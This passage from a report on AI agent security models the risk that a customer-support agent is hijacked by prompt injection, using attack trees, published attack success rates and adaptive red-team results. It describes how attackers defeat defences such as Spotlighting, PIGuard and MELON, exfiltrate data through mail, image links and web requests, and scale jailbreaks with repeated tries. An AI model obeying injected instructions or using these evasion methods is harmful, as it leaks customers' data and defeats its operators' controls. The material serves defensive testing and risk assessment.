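Analysts of AI systems have mostly given the leaves ratings instead of probabilities because they lack data. MATRA, the method of Van hamme and colleagues, is the most fully worked example. It starts from the table mentioned earlier, which matches an attacker's capability to the skill a step requires.

| Attacker's capability | Easy step | Moderate step | Hard step |
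|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

The analyst then rates how likely the step is to work against the controls in place (its residual likelihood) and combines the two ratings.

| Capability fit | Residual likelihood low | Residual likelihood moderate | Residual likelihood high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
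| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

To move up the tree, the analyst takes the highest rating among the alternatives for each objective, since attackers look for the easiest path. The analyst then takes the lowest rating across the objectives, since the attacker must achieve all of them. Finally, the analyst multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 3, to get a score between 1 and 9.

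In the OpenClaw case of the malicious customer, both objectives (hijacking the agent and getting the records out) are rated high, and so is the impact, which gives a score of 9. Confining the command line to a container leaves the score at 9, because the messaging tool and the chat program that automatically loads images both run outside the container, so the highest rating among the exits is still high. The two outbound controls, the list of permitted recipients and the cleaning of links, reduce every exit's rating to low and the score to 3.

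The low rating for email depends on the attacker's address not being on the permitted list. A support agent that has to answer anyone who writes in cannot exclude that address, so it would also need a check on whose data each reply contains.

When the impact is high, the only possible scores are 3, 6 and 9, so no control can bring the score below 3, and a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that the risk has fallen to a third, either. Van hamme and colleagues report the result only for the malicious customer, but their tables also imply one for stronger attackers. For the exits' ratings to fall from high to low as reported, the customer's fit with the decisive exits must be moderate. A competitor of moderate capability would have a high fit with the same exits, so the combined rating would fall only to moderate and the score would be 6. By these ratings, as in the firm's illustrative figures,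 the same outbound controls achieve less against a more capable attacker.

Two other scenarios from the same case study concern the booking platform's database. In the first, a competitor plants instructions on a web page that make the agent run an enormous query and bring the platform down. This scores 9, and limits on query time and cost reduce it to 3. The second has no attacker. The developer asks for a routine update, and the agent gets the query wrong and corrupts the bookings. This scores 6, and a read-only database role reduces it to 3. The container helps in neither case, because the agent needs the database to do its job. Each scenario needs a control on the step that makes it possible, and the analyst can find that step only by drawing the tree.

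*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies a similar method to a model of a healthcare system in which an agent routes patients' questions between a language model, medical records and outside services. It rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. For the attacker's goal of interfering in medical procedures, misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 20, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorised procedures 12, and mixing one patient's information into another's session 9. Prompt injection is the main method of attack for the top two because it needs neither medical knowledge nor special access.

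Nagaraja and Bahsi base their likelihood score on the single most plausible path and ignore the others. They note that if the hospital hardened the prompt interface, a less likely path, such as tampering with the model, could become the most likely one. Unlike MATRA, the study does not rate the attacker's capability separately. It includes the skill and knowledge that an attack requires in a single likelihood score, so an analyst cannot rerun the tree for a stronger attacker. For a risk that requires both an injection, rated 4, and a manipulation of the task routing, rated 2 to 3, the researchers settle on 3 as a balance, whereas MATRA's rule would take the lower rating. Neither choice is based on data, and the researchers leave validation by medical and security experts to future work.

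### Published success rates as leaf values

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) fills in the leaves with measured numbers. The tool builds attack graphs for applications made of several cooperating agents. In a graph, unlike a tree, one step can feed into several later ones. The analyst describes which agents take input from users, which reach the internet and which pass data to each other. A logic engine then applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this agent is vulnerable" and chains them into complete attacks. The numbers come from a database the researchers started, which has 44 records of attacks on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and their own tests. Many records include the attack's published success rate.

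The tool scores a step by multiplying the values of all its preconditions. Where several rules lead to the same intermediate goal, it uses the highest score, much as MATRA does within an objective. It then ranks the complete paths. In one of two case studies, a travel planner made of three agents sends a tourist to a dangerous address because the first agent passed on a malicious link. In the other, an automatic email responder leaks the contents of an inbox.

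The graphs contained every attack that the researchers had staged, but they had written the rules with those attacks in mind. An attack they had not thought of would be a better test. Another limitation is that the success rates come from other work. One record lists a 64% success rate for planting a malicious document in the reference material of a small Llama 3 model. The rate could be very different for another agent, even one built on the same model.

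It is easy in any tree to count the same event more than once, as the email responder also shows. Its rule for data leakage requires that the attacker has injected instructions, caused an email to be miscategorised and extracted the agents' own instructions. The last two also depend on the injection, so multiplying all the preconditions as described, through the chain of rules, counts the injection four times. If the injection works half the time, it should contribute a factor of 0.5, but it contributes 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, which makes the attack look eight times less likely than it is.

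Kordy and colleagues warn that calculating probabilities from the bottom of the tree up is valid only if the tree has no dependent actions. If it has them, the analyst can split the calculation on the shared step, which here is the injection. The analyst calculates the rest of the tree twice, once assuming that the injection worked and once assuming that it failed, and weights each result by the probability of that outcome. Lenin uses the same method for costs and shows that it always ends in a tree without repeated steps, although each repeated step can double the work. A quicker method for costs divides the price of a repeated step among the places where it occurs. This can make an attack look cheaper than it is but never more expensive, so a system that passes the test is still safe. *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power* tests newer methods for trees with repeated actions on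 a practical case.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Even if no step appears twice, several may succeed for the same reason. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email will probably also obey them on a web page, because the same model reads both. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of a knowledge base both depend on the system accepting outside content without checking it. An attacker who is good at one step is also likely to be good at the next.

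To see how much this matters, suppose the firm's medium level contains two equally common kinds of attacker. The leaf values below are again illustrative, and their averages match the medium column of the firm's table.

| | Stronger half | Weaker half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack by email | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Hijack by web page | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Data out by mail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
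| Data out by image link | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Data out by mail, with controls | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Data out by image link, with controls | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Root, no controls** | **0.656** | **0.045** | **0.350** |
| **Root, with controls** | **0.172** | **0.002** | **0.087** |

Without controls, the risk stays close to the 0.344 that the firm calculated before, because two errors from assuming independence nearly cancel. The OR rule overstates how much trying both ways in helps, because an attacker who fails at one tends to fail at the other. The AND rule understates the risk, because the attackers who hijack the agent are mostly the ones who can also get the data out. With controls, the second error is larger, and the risk is 0.087 instead of 0.059. Assuming independence therefore overstates the effect of the controls, which divide the risk by 4 instead of 6.

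A simple fix for the AND part of the problem is to measure the second step only in attacks where the first has succeeded. The probability that both steps succeed is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, whether or not they are independent. In the mixed example, a tester who looked only at hijacked agents would find that the data got out despite the controls 23% of the time, rather than 14.5%, and multiplying by that figure would give the correct probability. The firm can also split the level if it can test the two halves separately.

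MATRA's rule of highest and lowest, applied to the firm's probabilities, gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the three levels without controls, against 0.071, 0.344 and 0.745 under independence. The rule's figures are exactly right if a single shared cause decides every step, so that whenever a hard step succeeds, all the easier ones do too. Which set is closer to the true figures for an AI agent probably depends on the attack, and an analyst can calculate both in a minute.

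If the steps are independent, the rule overstates the risk when it takes the lowest value across objectives, because two uncertain steps are harder than one, and understates it when it takes the highest among alternatives, because several chances are better than one. For example, four independent exits that each work 30% of the time give the attacker a 76% chance that at least one will work, but the rule would put it at 30%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may understate risk where several moderate paths interact, and as a partial remedy they have the analyst also look at all feasible paths, not only the easiest. The analyst would then see the four exits but not how much they add to the risk.

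If the firm knows nothing about how the steps are related, it can still calculate an upper limit on the attack's chance of success. The chance that at least one alternative works is at most the sum of their chances, and the chance that two steps both work is at most the smaller of their two chances. With the outbound controls, the upper limits are 0.04 for a low-level attacker, 0.15 for a medium-level one and 0.50 for a high-level one. If the firm would make the same decision at 0.15 as at 0.059, it doesn't need to study the dependence further.

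### Missing branches and guessed leaves

Any route the analyst leaves out of the tree counts as impossible. Schneier suggests giving the finished tree to someone else to add to, repeatedly over months if necessary, but admits that people may still forget an attack. Van hamme and colleagues match their trees against public catalogues of attack techniques and a diagram of where data enters and leaves the system. This helps with known kinds of attack on unfamiliar systems, but not with kinds that no catalogue lists yet.

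Leaving an attack path out of the tree does the most harm after the firm has added defences. Suppose the support agent can open any web address. An attacker could then have it request an address that contains customer data, which is a third way out. We assume this exit has a probability of 0.5 for the medium attacker (illustrative, like the other figures). Without controls, it raises the root probability only from 0.344 to 0.375, because the attacker could already get data out through the other two exits. With controls on those two, it raises the root probability from 0.059 to 0.232. If the tree omitted this exit, the firm would believe it had divided its risk by 6 when it had divided it by only 1.6.

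So the firm should look hardest for missing branches just after a control has lowered the estimate at the root. One check is to ask testers to reach the root by any means, without showing them the tree. If they succeed by a route that is not on the tree, or succeed much more often than it predicts, the tree is wrong. The firm should also draw separate trees for leaks that do not involve the agent, such as an employee copying the database.

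The leaf values are often guesses, and some affect the root more than others. Halving the medium attacker's chance of hijacking the agent by email from 0.30 to 0.15 lowers the root without controls from 0.344 to 0.236, and doubling it to 0.60 raises the root to 0.561. Halving or doubling the web-page leaf moves the root only between 0.300 and 0.434. Once the controls are in place, the image-link leaf matters as much as the email leaf, and halving or doubling either one moves the root between about 0.04 and 0.10. A firm that can afford only two sets of tests should use them on those two leaves.

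The firm can use ranges for the leaves it cannot test. Raising the value of an attack leaf never lowers the value of the root, so using the most pessimistic plausible value for each leaf gives a pessimistic value for the whole tree. Lenin recommends this kind of upper bound over a single best estimate, because a best estimate can be too optimistic and make an insecure system look secure. If the pessimism is excessive, the firm will overspend on defence. If the pessimistic and optimistic values lead to different decisions, the firm knows that its guesses are too rough and knows which leaf to measure next.

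## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defence

The firm can replace guessed leaf values with measurements. It builds a copy of the support agent, with the same model, instructions, tools and filters but invented customer records, and has testers attack one leaf at a time. For the email leaf, a tester sends emails to the copy and counts a success whenever the agent makes a tool call that only the attacker wanted. Testing the exits requires an agent under the attacker's control, and hijacking one by email could take thousands of attempts. The tester can instead give the copy the attacker's goal as though it came from the firm, then check whether the outbound controls stop the data. This probably overstates the risk, since an agent that follows one hidden instruction may still refuse the next.

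A leaf value covers a whole attack, so the tester has to count campaigns rather than emails. A budget of 600 emails allows only 40 campaigns of 15 emails each. If 12 of the 40 succeed, the estimate is 0.30, which matches the firm's illustrative value for a medium attacker, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.45.

That interval covers only the luck of the draw. A poor choice of test attacker can cause a much larger error.

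### Two ways of adapting

Researchers use "adaptive" for two abilities, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names separately. A defence-adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries something, looks at the result and tries again. A test attacker needs both abilities, because a firm's defence stays the same for weeks or months after deployment, and real attackers can use that time to study it and practise attacking it.

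A fixed benchmark doesn't test the effect of an attacker's resources or skill, and the defence's developers may have used its attacks, or similar ones, to build the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how little adaptation it takes to change the result. Its attacker is a language model that rewrites an injection a few times, learning only how often each version worked, and doesn't know which defence it faces. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

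### Twelve defences, before and after

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the largest comparison of fixed and adaptive testing, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They include added prompt instructions, retraining on known attacks, filters on the model's input or output, and secret checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

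The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient methods rely on full access to the model. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Search keeps a pool of candidate attacks, has a language model rewrite the better ones and scores the results. The fourth family is attacks written by people, over 500 of whom took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work, and the attack success rate rose above 90% for most defences.

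Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. The attack success rate against it rose from about 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The table gives attack success rates against some of the injection defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. In each cell, the first figure is for the benchmark's own fixed attack and the second is for the search attack, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

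| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% is for MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, which scored only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack. The GPT-5 Mini column shows another weakness of fixed benchmarks. The fixed attack scored 0% in every entry, so a firm using that model could not tell from it whether any of these defences was worth having. Under the search attack, Spotlighting and PIGuard seemed to help on that model, and MELON seemed to help very little.

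Attacks on MELON also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again, since those calls must have come from the outside text. When the attacker didn't know this, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker did, the search produced injections that took effect only in the first run, and success rose to 95%.

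Human contestants did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single automated run, but the best individual who tried all 29 also did slightly better than the search, at 75%. The contestants did not know that some of the agents had defences.

The contest is less useful for measuring how much a defence helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. The two challenges probably drew different people or different amounts of effort, since Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. Similar differences could mislead a firm that compares two rounds of its own human testing.

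### What carries over to current products

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and gave their attackers a large computing budget. A 99% success rate therefore doesn't belong in the leaf for an attacker with $1,000. The search also received feedback, such as a filter's confidence score after each try, that a stranger with an email account would not get. They tested published defences one at a time on models from 2025, whereas full products in 2026 may combine better-trained models with several filters and monitoring.

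Newer models resist jailbreaks better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested automated jailbreaks against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a role-play template, worked in only 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A tree search, in which an attacking model rewrites the request after each refusal and pursues the most promising versions, succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

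These rates aren't directly comparable, because the study counted each of the six disguises it tried on a request as a separate attempt, but counted a whole tree search as one. Even if every successful disguise had unlocked a different request, the disguises together would have unlocked only 1.0% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, so adaptive search was still at least eight times as effective. The study tested jailbreaks, without the filters and monitoring of a finished product, so its rates are not estimates for the support agent. But they suggest that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks persists, at much lower success rates. Newer releases are not always more robust. Tree search succeeded on 8.75% of requests against the later Fable 5.1, though with a different attacking model.

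The most recent evidence on indirect injection comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 16 cooperating AI agents searched for injections against several models, with the defences outside the models switched off. Attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. The attacker's goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, so the test measured whether a model follows instructions from outside text, not whether it recognises a crime.

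Architectural controls have held up better so far, but they have been tested less. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Of five defences with near-zero attack success rates on fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls by explicit rules, also withstood the rewritten attacks of Ma and colleagues. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that researchers have tested most such controls only on fixed benchmarks, as they once did with the filters that later failed. In their trial, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one hand-written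 attack template and a small, weak model, so a determined attacker might still succeed.

### A test procedure

The firm's test should imitate each attacker level in turn. Attackers who can rehearse will look for working attacks mostly on their own copy of the agent, then send relatively few emails to the real one. So the test needs one budget for practice on the copy and another for emails to the real agent. All the figures in this plan are illustrative.

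| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tries on a separate copy | None | 100 | 800 |
| Emails in the campaign that counts | 3 | 15 | 300 |
| Test attackers | Published attacks, lightly edited | An automated rewriter and a hired tester | Automated search, a trained attacking model and a team of experts |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | Which products are common | Everything |
| Feedback during practice | None | The copy's replies | Replies, filter scores and tool calls |

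Within each level, the tester records whether the attacker had succeeded after 1, 3, 10 and more tries, and repeats the test with larger practice budgets. One long campaign can give the results for all the smaller numbers of tries, as in the Google DeepMind test, which had results at 150 and 320 tries. But someone with 300 emails can use the first few to explore, so the early part of a long campaign may understate what an attacker with only three emails could do. It is safer to test attackers with few tries separately.

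Testing needs several types of attacker because each misses weaknesses that others find. Automated attackers in particular tend to repeat themselves. A study by He and colleagues compared two methods for training an attacking model. One method's attacker succeeded in 69% of its training attacks and the other's in 33%, but the agent hardened against the more successful attacker's discoveries was weaker. Under the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, it failed 47.5% of the time, against 27.5% for the other agent. The researchers attribute this partly to the attacker finding one trick and rewording it thousands of times. A firm that counted those successes as separate discoveries would greatly overestimate how much it had tested.

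For the same reason, the firm should hide some scenarios and kinds of attack from anyone who builds or tunes the defence, and use them only in the final test. It also has to decide whether the attacker may carry lessons from one scenario to the next, which is realistic for a criminal group that attacks many firms but not for a bored customer. When Kurakin and colleagues let their strongest attacker carry lessons over, starting with no stored strategies, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries fell from 35% to 5%.

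The scenarios should resemble the agent's real work, including vague requests. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets outside text determine what the agent does. Nearly all of a support agent's requests may be of this kind, such as "Deal with this customer's email", so testing it only with precise requests would underestimate the risk.

The firm should write down the stopping rule before the first try. If testers stop when the results look good, or continue until something works, the success rate depends partly on when they chose to stop. Kurakin and colleagues ended each search at the first success, when every attacking agent had used its 20 tries, or at an overall limit on time or cost. Unplanned stops also affect results. A software fault ended one of Franco's campaigns against Fable 5 after 27 of 55 categories of request, so its total is only a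 lower bound. Stopping at the first success is reasonable for measuring whether a campaign succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the successful attack was reliable or lucky. The tester can check by replaying the attack on fresh copies of the agent with different user requests.

Finally, people should check the attacks that are scored as successes. A program can detect whether the agent called a particular tool. In most scenarios, the contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* combined such a check with a language model that judged whether the agent's reply concealed the attack. Judgements by models alone are less dependable. In Franco's study, five models reviewed the successes that a first model had flagged, and at least four had to agree to confirm one. They confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes, depending on the campaign. Attackers that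 learn from a score can also learn to exploit the scoring. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand.

A panel that reviews only flagged successes cannot find successes that the first judge missed, so the firm should also read a sample of the attacks marked as failures. It should also record how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, because a defence that stopped the agent from doing anything would block every attack. With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

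### What zero successes show

When every attack in a test fails, the result still gives an upper bound on the success rate. If each of n independent tries has probability p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n for n above about 30. For the 6,000 failed attempts in the email challenge that Willison discusses, the bound is 3/6,000, the 0.05% quoted earlier. This is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, not an estimate. If the true rate were 0.05%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

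But the tries were not independent. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), which covers the first 4,000 emails, reports that one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Such variations tend to fail together. If each of the roughly 2,000 participants counts as one trial, the bound is 0.15% per person. The agent also changed during the challenge. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails as probable injections, and the organiser had to restart it several times. Around email 500, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. If the agent was unsuspecting only for the first 500 emails, the bound for an unsuspecting agent is 0.6%, twelve times the original figure. The firm's agent will mostly read honest mail, so it will have no such warning.

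The bound also doesn't cover more persistent attackers. Irarrázaval writes that most people made one-off attempts, and considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous. The participants averaged three attempts each. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) had nearly the same number of participants, but they averaged about 900 attempts each. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and broke all 22 models. Those models were older, so persistence doesn't explain the whole difference in results.

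Kurakin and colleagues' results show the danger more clearly because the target stayed the same. Three weaker attackers each failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with 150 tries per scenario. A tester with only those attackers would have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of scenarios were vulnerable. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of tries.

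Finding no successful attacks is more convincing when there is a reason to expect that result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an adaptive attacker that eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but extracted no secrets when a filter written in ordinary program code checked each response before delivery. With no leaks in 15,000 attacks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.02%. Persuading the model does not change the filter's code, so an attacker has to find a form of the secret that the code fails to catch. The support agent's filter would have a harder task than spotting a few planted secrets, because it would also have to tell one customer's record from another's.

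The firm cannot copy the 0.05% into its tree, because Irarrázaval had told the agent never to run commands or send data out in response to an email, whereas a support agent has to look things up and reply when customers ask. The firm could instead run its own test at the low attacker level, with 600 separate campaigns mixed into ordinary customer mail and the agent's memory cleared between them. If none succeeded, the upper bound would be 0.5% per campaign, and the firm could lower its illustrative probability of a low attacker hijacking the agent by email from 0.10 to 0.005. The values for medium and high attackers would stay the same until stronger testers had tried to hijack the agent.

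## Measuring how success grows with tries and money

A test measures how often attacks succeed within a few set numbers of tries, such as 1, 3 and 15. Real attackers may make 5 tries or 300, and most also have limited budgets. To estimate success at numbers of tries it didn't test, the firm needs a rule for how success grows with tries, but the textbook rule fits most of the published data badly.

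### The formula for independent tries

If every try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier tries, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, as in the calculation for zero successes, so

success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten tries, 63% within 100 and over 99.9% within 1,000. If this formula were right, a patient attacker would eventually beat any imperfect agent.

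Results that Anthropic published in November 2025 can be used to check the formula. Gray Swan ran attacks from an earlier contest against five models and recorded the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked on several models. The first three columns below show the measured rates, as listed in Willison (2025), *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The next two show the results of applying the formula to the one-try rate.

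| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | Formula, 10 tries | Formula, 100 tries | Two groups, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | 100% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% | 99.9% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% | 34% |

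The formula's estimates are too high in every row, and the error is largest at 100 tries for the most robust model. The benchmark also contains jailbreaks and direct attacks, and it is unclear from the chart's title, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", which kinds of attack the figures cover. The figures are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about any particular email agent.

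### Scenarios that differ in difficulty

The formula applies the average p to every scenario, but scenarios differ in difficulty, and attackers within one level can differ in ability. When difficulty or ability varies and the attacker does not improve, the formula overstates the chance of success within k tries.

A model with two groups of scenarios matches the Opus 4.5 results closely. It assumes that each try has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios, and that no attack in the set works on the rest. The predicted success rates are 0.63 × 0.075 = 4.7% for one try, 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) = 34% for ten, and 63% for 100.

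This is good evidence against a single p for all scenarios, but it does not show that 37% of them are safe. The model has two adjustable numbers and only three measurements to match, and other models fit about as well. For example, if 55% of scenarios break on 8.4% of tries and the other 45% on 0.2%, the success rates at 1, 10 and 100 tries are 4.7%, 33.0% and 63.2%. At 1,000 tries, the first model still predicts 63%, while the second predicts 94%. The measurements stop at 100 tries, so we cannot use them to distinguish a scenario that never breaks from one that breaks once in 500 tries. Contestants also wrote the attacks in advance, so a scenario that resisted all of them may still fall to a new one.

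The close fit may also be partly luck. The last column of the table applies the same method to every model, treating the 100-try rate as the share of breakable scenarios. For the other four models, the method overestimates the ten-try result by 4 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that their scenarios range from easy to hard instead of falling into two groups.

Counts for individual scenarios are more direct evidence that difficulty varies. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports tests in which the agent worked through a graphical interface by clicking and typing. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded on 0.54% of them, or 15 of 2,800 tries. All 15 successes came in one scenario. If every scenario had been equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14.

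A tester with data like these should calculate success within k tries for each scenario and then average. If a scenario had c successes in n tries, the chance that k of those tries, picked at random, include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the Opus 5 test, this gives 3.9% within ten tries and 7.1% within 200. Applying the simple formula to the overall rate of 0.54% gives 5.3% and 66%. The shortcut does little harm over a few tries and a great deal over many.

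### Power laws

Researchers first observed this slow growth in jailbreaks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues sent the same forbidden request thousands of times with random changes such as shuffled letters and odd capitalisation. With 10,000 samples per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each tenfold increase in samples divided the negative logarithm of the success rate by roughly the same factor, a pattern called a power law. When success is near 100%, this quantity almost equals the failure rate.

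This was puzzling, because the formula for independent tries predicts that the failure rate falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The failure rate on each problem does fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average across problems, because a few have extremely small chances of success and remain unsolved long after the rest are solved.

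After k tries, almost every scenario with p well above 1/k has broken, and almost none with p well below 1/k has. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share of scenarios with p below 1/k. If that share is proportional to (1/k)ᵃ for some number a, then ten times as many tries divides it by 10ᵃ. It falls to a tenth when a is 1, but only to about half when a is 0.3.

In the later Gray Swan results, Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern well. Suppose the values of p range from 0 to 1 with density 7(1 − p)⁶, so that most scenarios are hard and a few are easy. The share unbroken after k tries is then exactly 7/(7 + k), which is a power law with a = 1 once k is large. This formula predicts success rates of 12.5%, 58.8% and 93.5% for 1, 10 and 100 tries, and Gemini 3 Pro's measured rates were 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0%. The same family of curves does not fit Opus 4.5. A curve that matches its rates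 at 1 and 100 tries predicts about 27% at 10 tries, well below the measured 33.6%. A firm should therefore assume neither a power law nor independence for its own agent.

### Attackers who learn between tries

The analysis so far assumes that later tries are no more likely to succeed than the first. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance of success over a given number of tries.

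*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) measured how jailbreak success grows with tries on four models with public weights. An automated attacker wrote a simulated conversation, sent it to the target model, had another model score the reply from 0 to 5 for harm, and used the scored conversations as examples for its next attempt. It had up to 100 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which the attacker had obtained a nearly complete harmful answer (a score of at least 4) or a fully harmful one (5).

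| | At least 4: 10 tries | 50 | 100 | Score 5: 10 tries | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 46% | 72% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% | 94% |

The researchers conclude that returns diminish and that most gains come early. That is fair for the three weaker models but doubtful for gpt-oss 120B. After ten tries, 36 of the 50 requests had not produced a fully harmful answer. The next 40 tries succeeded on nine of those 36, and the 50 after that on 13 of the remaining 27. If the attacker had not been learning, progress should have slowed, because the remaining requests would have been the hardest. With only 50 requests, chance could also explain the pattern.

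Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 4 Argon supports the same conclusion. Its attackers broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries. From that, the independence formula predicts about 26 within 320 tries, but they broke 34. Differences in difficulty between scenarios can only push the result below the formula's prediction, so a higher result suggests that the attackers learned as they went, although sampling error could account for much of this gap too. The formula gives a rough upper limit for an attacker who works through a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker who learns can exceed it.

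### What developers report

Most of the current figures for attack success at several numbers of tries come from Anthropic's system cards. The next table shows results on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, which uses a fixed set of attacks. The July columns are from the Opus 5 card, and the September columns are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| | July: 1 try | July: within 15 | September: 1 try | September: within 10 | September: within 15 |
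|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | – | – | – |

The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models come from Anthropic's card. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra filters, and tested the Claude models without their injection-specific filters. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Luna's rate is more than twice Sol's. A firm that runs its support agent on a less capable model in the same family to save money cannot assume that the more capable model's attack success rate applies.

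Because Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark between the two cards, a row should not be read across from July to September as a trend.

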